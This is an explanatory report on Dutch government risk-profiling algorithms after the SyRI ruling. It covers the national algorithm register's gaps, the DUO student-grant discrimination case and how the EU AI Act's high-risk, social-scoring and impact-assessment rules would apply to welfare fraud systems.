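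By 2024 a foreign case, *SCHUFA*, had more influence than SyRI on the parliamentary argument about risk profiles. In the April debate, Six Dijkstra and the Christian Democrat Krul based their questions on this EU Court of Justice ruling on credit scores. Six Dijkstra said the state's own lawyer had concluded from the ruling that opaque risk profiles were most probably illegal without specific legislation. Krul feared that it would also apply to simple rules, such as flagging tax returns with high deductions and a low income. The argument was still going on in June 2026, when the cabinet sent parliament its *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), a response to a study of how public bodies select people for checks. The study had started from five safeguards drawn up by the data protection authority. The NPD, a network of public service bodies that commissioned the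 study, accepted its recommendations but called automated risk selection essential to their work.

### What a register entry tells the public

The Algorithm Register includes an algorithm that helps the health and youth care inspectorate decide which new healthcare providers to look at first. Like SyRI, it helps an inspectorate choose whom to examine, but it assesses organisations rather than individuals. New providers fill in a registration form, and a decision tree with fixed rules then helps rank them by priority. According to the entry, the algorithm is classed as "impactful" and is in use, and the inspectorate has carried out a data protection impact assessment.

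Outsiders can therefore learn from the summary that the system exists, what type of method it uses and where its data come from. The SyRI court could not verify even the method. But the summary omits the individual indicators and their weights, so a provider cannot work out why it was ranked first. The mention of an impact assessment also doesn't show that anyone has tested whether the highest-ranked providers break the rules more often. The SyRI court had wanted to know how the Inspectorate validated its model.

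The entries vary widely in quality because each public body writes its own. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarises a review by the government's internal audit service of 37 entries from ten national organisations. The organisations had almost always filled in the administrative fields properly, but in the field for weighing advantages and disadvantages they listed almost only advantages. Two thirds of the entries left the impact assessment field empty, and outsiders could not follow a third of the entries. Szabó told the Senate in the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2025) that the interior ministry checks each entry before publication, so these gaps got past that check.

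A public website also does not tell people when an algorithm has selected them, and the SyRI court had counted this lack of notice among the defects it found. Senators pointed Szabó to French law, which requires public bodies to disclose when they base a decision on an algorithm and invalidates decisions that lack this notice. The lower house had adopted a motion asking for notice whenever an algorithm or risk profile contributes to a decision. In May 2025 Szabó was still analysing responses to a consultation on the subject. He suggested that decision letters might one day refer to the register, but a person whom an algorithm selects for a check that ends without a decision might still not be told.

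### What is missing from the register

The register held about 340 algorithms in April 2024, according to the committee debate. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) listed 1,450 published descriptions and 513 affiliated organisations on 5 June 2026. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, Utrecht 45, The Hague 43 and Rotterdam 28. Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined but published nothing, and Gouda and Bloemendaal had not joined. Bloemendaal is the wealthy municipality that the SyRI judges had contrasted with the neighbourhoods under investigation.

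Publishing many algorithms does not mean a city has good control over them. Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* reported that Amsterdam's own audit office found the city had too little control over its algorithms, even though it was ahead of other municipalities in publishing them. The city had properly examined only one for fairness and did not have a full overview of those it used.

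Registration was voluntary at first. Parliament had asked for an obligation, but the government chose to wait for the AI Act before making registration compulsory. Ministries later promised to register at least their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024). In 2025 the justice and asylum ministries told the Tweede Kamer of a "registration duty" covering 32 algorithms and AI systems, with exceptions where publication would harm criminal investigations. Ministries' promises to parliament do not bind municipalities. The AI Act will add legal duties for high-risk systems. Monterie's *AP waarschuwt* (2026) reports that one of these, an impact test before use, becomes compulsory only in December 2027.

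The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks central government spending and policy, surveyed the government's AI systems in October 2024. Organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they reported, and of a third of the high-risk ones. Their assessment methods ranged from privacy tests to homemade checklists. Only 5 per cent of systems were in the register. Ergin applied that figure to all AI systems, while the senators applied it to high-risk systems, which would be considerably more worrying. Szabó replied that experiments without effects on the public, and systems with mainly indirect effects, did not have to be registered, so nobody could tell from the report how many entries were missing.

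The Court of Audit had also warned that organisations had an incentive to classify systems as less than high-risk to escape the stricter EU rules. Szabó disagreed, because supervisors could punish a wrong classification. Organising registration around AI may also miss harmful systems that don't learn from data. SyRI, by the state's account, was a set of fixed indicators in a decision tree. The internal auditors found in 2026 that the government's guidance on algorithms focused on AI and gave less coverage to automated risk selection. Six of the eight organisations they examined had barely known the guidance existed.

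The tax authority has made some progress. The finance ministry told the Tweede Kamer in 2025 that the authority had dealt with 39 of its 84 impactful algorithms, resulting in 35 published entries. The agency that now pays benefits was to follow in 2026. On 5 December 2026, however, it was still using an unregistered algorithm to look for parents who might have to repay a large amount of childcare benefit, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

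This algorithm, in use since 2022, is meant to prevent another scandal. It finds parents who may need help reporting changes in their income or living situation, and the agency offers them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. In May 2025 the Court of Audit warned that what parents told their advisers could be used for supervision or fraud detection, because colleagues who looked for abuse could read the advisers' notes. The purpose limitation principle exists to prevent such reuse.

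### The student grants that the register did not catch

DUO pays higher grants to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 it used a risk profile to decide which of them to check, partly through home visits. The profile assigned a higher risk to students in vocational education, younger students and those living close to their parents. It did not use nationality or origin. In June 2023 journalists reported that the checks fell mainly on students with a migration background, after lawyers noticed that almost all their clients in these cases had one. DUO stopped using the profile. In March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral rule had put one group at a disadvantage. It later promised to repay the affected students.

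When the journalists published their findings, the national register had existed for six months and had not revealed the discrimination. An entry listing DUO's three criteria would have helped critics ask questions, but it would not have shown whom DUO selected. To establish the bias, researchers had to link the selected students to the national statistics office's data on their origin. DUO could have published all its indicators, the response Appelman and colleagues feared from a state, without disclosing the discrimination.

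The case led parliament to adopt a motion, a month before the April 2024 debate, for a compulsory periodic inspection of algorithms, comparable to the roadworthiness test for cars. In 2025 the education ministry told the Tweede Kamer that it had so far identified one DUO algorithm for the register and no high-risk AI systems in the ministry. A simple profile like the one used for student grants might not count as AI, so a periodic inspection would have to cover ordinary selection rules to detect similar profiles.

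It would also need data that public bodies are usually forbidden to use. The GDPR treats ethnic origin as special-category data, and the rule that protects people from profiling by origin also makes it harder to prove that profiling has affected them unequally. In September 2026 the data protection authority accepted that the tax authority may use special-category data in exceptional cases to check for discrimination, as Monterie reports in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (2026). Two months later the data protection authority found that the tax authority had by then examined only 3 of 100 algorithms, according to Drimble's *Belastingdienst hield tot dusverre slechts 3 van 100 algoritmes tegen het licht* (2026).

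## Welfare systems as high-risk AI under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which the Dutch government was waiting for before making registration compulsory, became law in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and classes others as high-risk. High-risk systems must meet a set of requirements before anyone may sell or use them. Annex III lists most of the high-risk uses. Point 5(a) covers AI systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it, so a ministry that builds its own system has both sets of duties.

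### How welfare benefits entered the high-risk list

The European Commission published its White Paper on AI on 19 February 2020, two weeks after the SyRI judgment, so the judgment had hardly any time to influence the text. Preparatory work had begun in 2018, when the Commission set up an expert group on AI, according to its *Impact Assessment* (2021). The White Paper proposed strict rules only where both the sector and the particular use carried significant risks, and a footnote listed social security as a part of the public sector that might qualify.

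The judgment had more time to influence the proposal of April 2021, in which the Commission now listed specific uses in an annex. Point 5(a) of the annex was already close to its final wording. Parliament and the member states later limited it to "essential" benefits and services and explicitly added healthcare. They also expanded what is now Recital 58 to cover decisions on whether people are "legitimately entitled" to a benefit. This brings the text closer to systems like SyRI, which checked people who were already receiving money.

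The Commission had also ordered a study of the risks. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) warned that risk modelling and social scoring by governments could discriminate against the people social support is meant to help. The warning applies to SyRI, but also to other systems. From 2014, Polish job centres used a tool that sorted jobseekers into three categories, the third of which received very little help. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it in 2019 because parliament had not authorised the profiling, as Human Rights Watch's *How the EU’s Flawed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Endangers the Social Safety Net* recounts. Because such cases were already known, the timing and subject of point 5(a) are weak evidence that it came from the Dutch judgment.

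### What campaigners asked for

Campaigners used SyRI in the debate over the proposal. In November 2021 Human Rights Watch called it a "cautionary tale" about risk scoring and summarised the judgment. That same week EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, also cited the case in *Artificial intelligence* (2021) and called the proposal a weak defence against such systems. EDRi wrote of harm on a vast scale to poor and migrant communities. That description is hard to reconcile with SyRI, which the state used in only five projects, and better fits the childcare benefits scandal.

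Human Rights Watch wanted the EU to ban systems that use people's past behaviour to predict whether they might commit fraud. Lawmakers refused and left welfare fraud prediction among the high-risk uses. They accepted a smaller demand, extending the proposed ban on social scoring from public authorities to private companies.

The campaigners had more success with duties for the bodies that use AI. The 2021 proposal imposed the full requirements on an agency that built its own fraud software, but far fewer duties on one that bought the same software. Human Rights Watch asked that bodies using AI assess its effects on human rights before deployment and publish the result. The European Parliament included such an assessment in its negotiating position in June 2023. A narrower version became the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) in Article 27, which is compulsory for public bodies and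 some private deployers.

Human Rights Watch also objected that the planned EU database of high-risk systems might show, for example, that an Irish company sold fraud-detection software in France, but not which French agencies used it. The final Act requires public authorities to register their own use of high-risk systems. It also lets people complain to a supervisory authority, which the original proposal did not.

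These changes match what campaigners wanted, but that does not prove lawmakers made them because of SyRI. Other organisations also asked for impact assessments, and Human Rights Watch based its argument on systems in Ireland, France, Austria, Poland and the United Kingdom as well as the Netherlands.

### Whether SyRI was AI at all

The Act would apply to SyRI only if SyRI was an AI system, and during the negotiations lawmakers made this harder to show. The 2021 proposal also covered software that follows rules written by its designers, as Human Rights Watch pointed out. SyRI would easily have met that definition. The European Commission wrote in its impact assessment that most AI systems at the time were rule-based.

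Article 3(1) of the final Act requires that an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12 excludes systems that automatically apply rules defined solely by people. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines also exclude basic data processing and some simple prediction methods.

The state described SyRI as a simple decision tree with fixed indicators and no machine learning. If officials chose the indicators, points and cut-off themselves, SyRI would fall under Recital 12's exclusion of systems based on rules defined solely by people. A lawyer could argue that SyRI was still AI because the recital also covers "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which draw conclusions from knowledge encoded by experts. But if every set of expert rules counted as such an approach, the exclusion would apply to very few systems.

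The argument for applying the Act is stronger if software helped build the decision tree. A program can derive a tree from thousands of past investigations, and designers can then fix it before use. Such a tree is still learned from data, and the Act does not require a system to keep learning after deployment. The Inspectorate adjusted SyRI's model using investigators' findings, but the state never disclosed whether staff did this by judgment or calculation.

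The Act probably covers a risk model produced by a learning program, but not an identical model whose scores people chose. Suppose experienced inspectors agree to give 3 points for a mismatched address and 6 for an unknown bank account, and another team's learning program arrives at the same scores from past cases. Both models would select the same residents.

If the state described SyRI accurately, it was probably not an AI system. The Hague District Court could not verify that description, and a supervisor would have the same difficulty today. The Act's documentation duties would show how the designers built the model, but they apply only if the model is AI. The SyRI legislation left room for deep learning, so a later version of SyRI could have come under the Act without any change in Dutch law.

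### Selecting people for a fraud check

If a SyRI-like system did count as AI, it would also have to fall under one of the uses in Annex III. The annex is exhaustive, and point 5(a) lists neither fraud nor the investigation of people. The state could therefore argue that point 5(a) does not cover such a system because a risk report merely started an investigation.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) give the example of a system that searches benefit applications for signs of fraud and flags some of them for an official to investigate. The Commission considers it high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The system is high-risk even though an official decides whether the claim is fraudulent, because classification depends on what the system is for.

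The example concerns new applications, while SyRI also examined people who were already receiving benefits. However, the European Commission also counts later checks as evaluations of eligibility if they may show that someone was overpaid. Point 5(b), on credit scoring, supports this reading because it exempts the detection of financial fraud, while point 5(a) contains no such exemption.

SyRI also looked for tax and labour-law fraud. The European Commission does not regard tax remission as a benefit, and it excludes non-punitive tax checks from the law enforcement uses in point 6. A version of SyRI that looked only for tax fraud might therefore fall outside both point 5(a) and point 6. A version that also looked for benefit fraud would still fall under point 5(a), as long as it evaluated individuals and not just companies.

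The Act applies more clearly to the model in the childcare benefits scandal than to SyRI. The tax authority's risk classification model used machine learning, so there is little doubt that it was AI. Childcare benefit is a payment to parents, not a tax remission, and the European Commission lists family benefits and childcare among the services that point 5(a) covers. A model scoring applications for that benefit would almost certainly have been high-risk.

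Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that cannot materially influence a decision, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The Dutch state might have called SyRI preparatory, since analysts at the Inspectorate made the final selection. According to the European Commission, software can be preparatory if it looks up the relevant legal provisions for an official, but not if it evaluates the individual case. Scoring or ranking the data is not a narrow procedural task either.

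A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption, and both sides in the SyRI case agreed that SyRI profiled people. But profiling matters only at this last step. It does not turn hand-written rules into AI or bring a use within Annex III if the annex does not list it.

The Commission's draft guidelines do not bind the courts, and the final text may differ. Only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national supervisors will probably follow the Commission's view, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*.

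### The ban on social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) bans AI systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the resulting score leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

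Human Rights Watch doubted in 2021 that the proposed ban would cover SyRI. The ban's wording seemed to target a single, general score that might decide whether someone could board a plane or get a loan, while SyRI had a narrower purpose.

The final wording leaves some room to challenge a system like SyRI. SyRI could combine data from unrelated parts of life, such as civic integration and health insurance, and a high score could lead to an investigation. The state would answer that the data helped it check whether benefits went to the right people.

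The Commission discussed a similar case in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices. A welfare agency may not predict fraud from characteristics with no apparent connection to it, such as the nationality of someone's spouse, but it may use relevant data it has collected lawfully. By this test, an agency could defend treating low water consumption as a sign that nobody lives at an address, but it would find it much harder to defend using a poor result in a civic integration course.

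Whether the ban would have applied to SyRI therefore depends on indicators that the state never disclosed. The Hague District Court did not consider SyRI inherently disproportionate, which would help the state, but the judges reached that view without having seen the model.

### The Act's duties and the court's objections

The provider of a high-risk system must document the system's design, logic, data and testing, and supervisors can demand this documentation. This would remedy much of what the court criticised, because an independent supervisor could check what type of algorithm the model used and how the Inspectorate had validated it. The provider must also check its data for possible biases, so it could no longer leave the question of discrimination unexamined.

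But the file does not become public. The EU database contains a short description of a system's purpose, data and operating logic, and a summary of the FRIA, but it does not have to list the individual indicators or their weights. As with the Dutch register, residents could learn from it that the system exists, but not why it selected them. If the authorities classed a system as law enforcement, its entry would go into a section closed to the public. Human Rights Watch raised a similar worry in 2021 about exemptions from disclosure, because police and prosecutors could request SyRI's results.

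The Act does more to prevent people from being left uninformed, as they were under SyRI. Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. On a natural reading, this includes residents whom the system scored but did not flag, a group the court was concerned about.

Article 86 adds a right to an explanation, but only for someone affected by a decision that is based on the system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects. A resident whose score led to no further action could not use it. A resident with a risk report would have a better claim, since the Hague court held that the report itself had a significant effect. The state could still argue that choosing someone for a check is not yet a decision. The EU Court of Justice addressed the same dispute over credit scores in *SCHUFA*. A successful claimant would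 learn what role the system played and the main elements of the decision, but not necessarily the points for each indicator.

The rules on human oversight have also become stricter since the proposal. Human Rights Watch complained that the proposal gave agencies using AI no oversight duties of their own, and that staff might be afraid to overrule the software. The final Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, but it lacks a clause from an early draft that would have let staff disregard the system without fear of negative consequences. SyRI already had human reviewers, and an oversight duty alone would not make public how they made their decisions.

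The FRIA comes closest to the review that the court wanted for each project. Before first using a system, the deployer must describe how and how often it will use it, which groups it may affect, what harm they could face, who will supervise it and what happens if things go wrong. A municipality planning to use SyRI in a poor neighbourhood would have to write down how the project could harm the residents. Some of these questions overlap with the Dutch IAMA, but the FRIA is a legal obligation.

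Yet the deployer carries out the assessment itself. It must send the results to the supervisor, but it does not need approval before it starts. In similar cases it may also rely on an earlier assessment, much as the Dutch state relied on a single data protection assessment for SyRI. The provider of a welfare system may likewise declare for itself that the system meets the requirements. The Act therefore still does not require independent review before the authorities link the data.

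The Act also does not establish whether a project is proportionate. The European Commission writes that classifying a use as high-risk does not make it lawful under other rules. A government could document its model, inform every resident and complete a FRIA, and still violate Article 8 ECHR by linking far more data than it needs.

The choice of neighbourhood would also remain largely outside the Act, because officials chose where to run SyRI without using an algorithm. The European Commission's draft guidance on law enforcement also leaves out systems that analyse areas without profiling individuals. A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) would have to name the groups affected, which might expose a pattern of projects in poor districts, but the Act does not require the authorities to choose other districts.

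### When the rules apply

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for the uses in Annex III, including welfare, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

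One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. A provider that follows the official standards can presume it meets the matching requirements of the Act, but the standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

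The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These sections contain the classification rules, the main duties of providers and deployers, and the FRIA. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so people can probably make little use of it before December 2027. The ban on social scoring already applies.

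The form for the FRIA is also still a draft, which the Commission published on 16 November 2026. Its AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office is looking for deployers to try the form on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

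Welfare agencies may have even longer to make systems already in use comply. The 2024 text of the Act gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to do this for older high-risk systems, ten years after the court ended SyRI.
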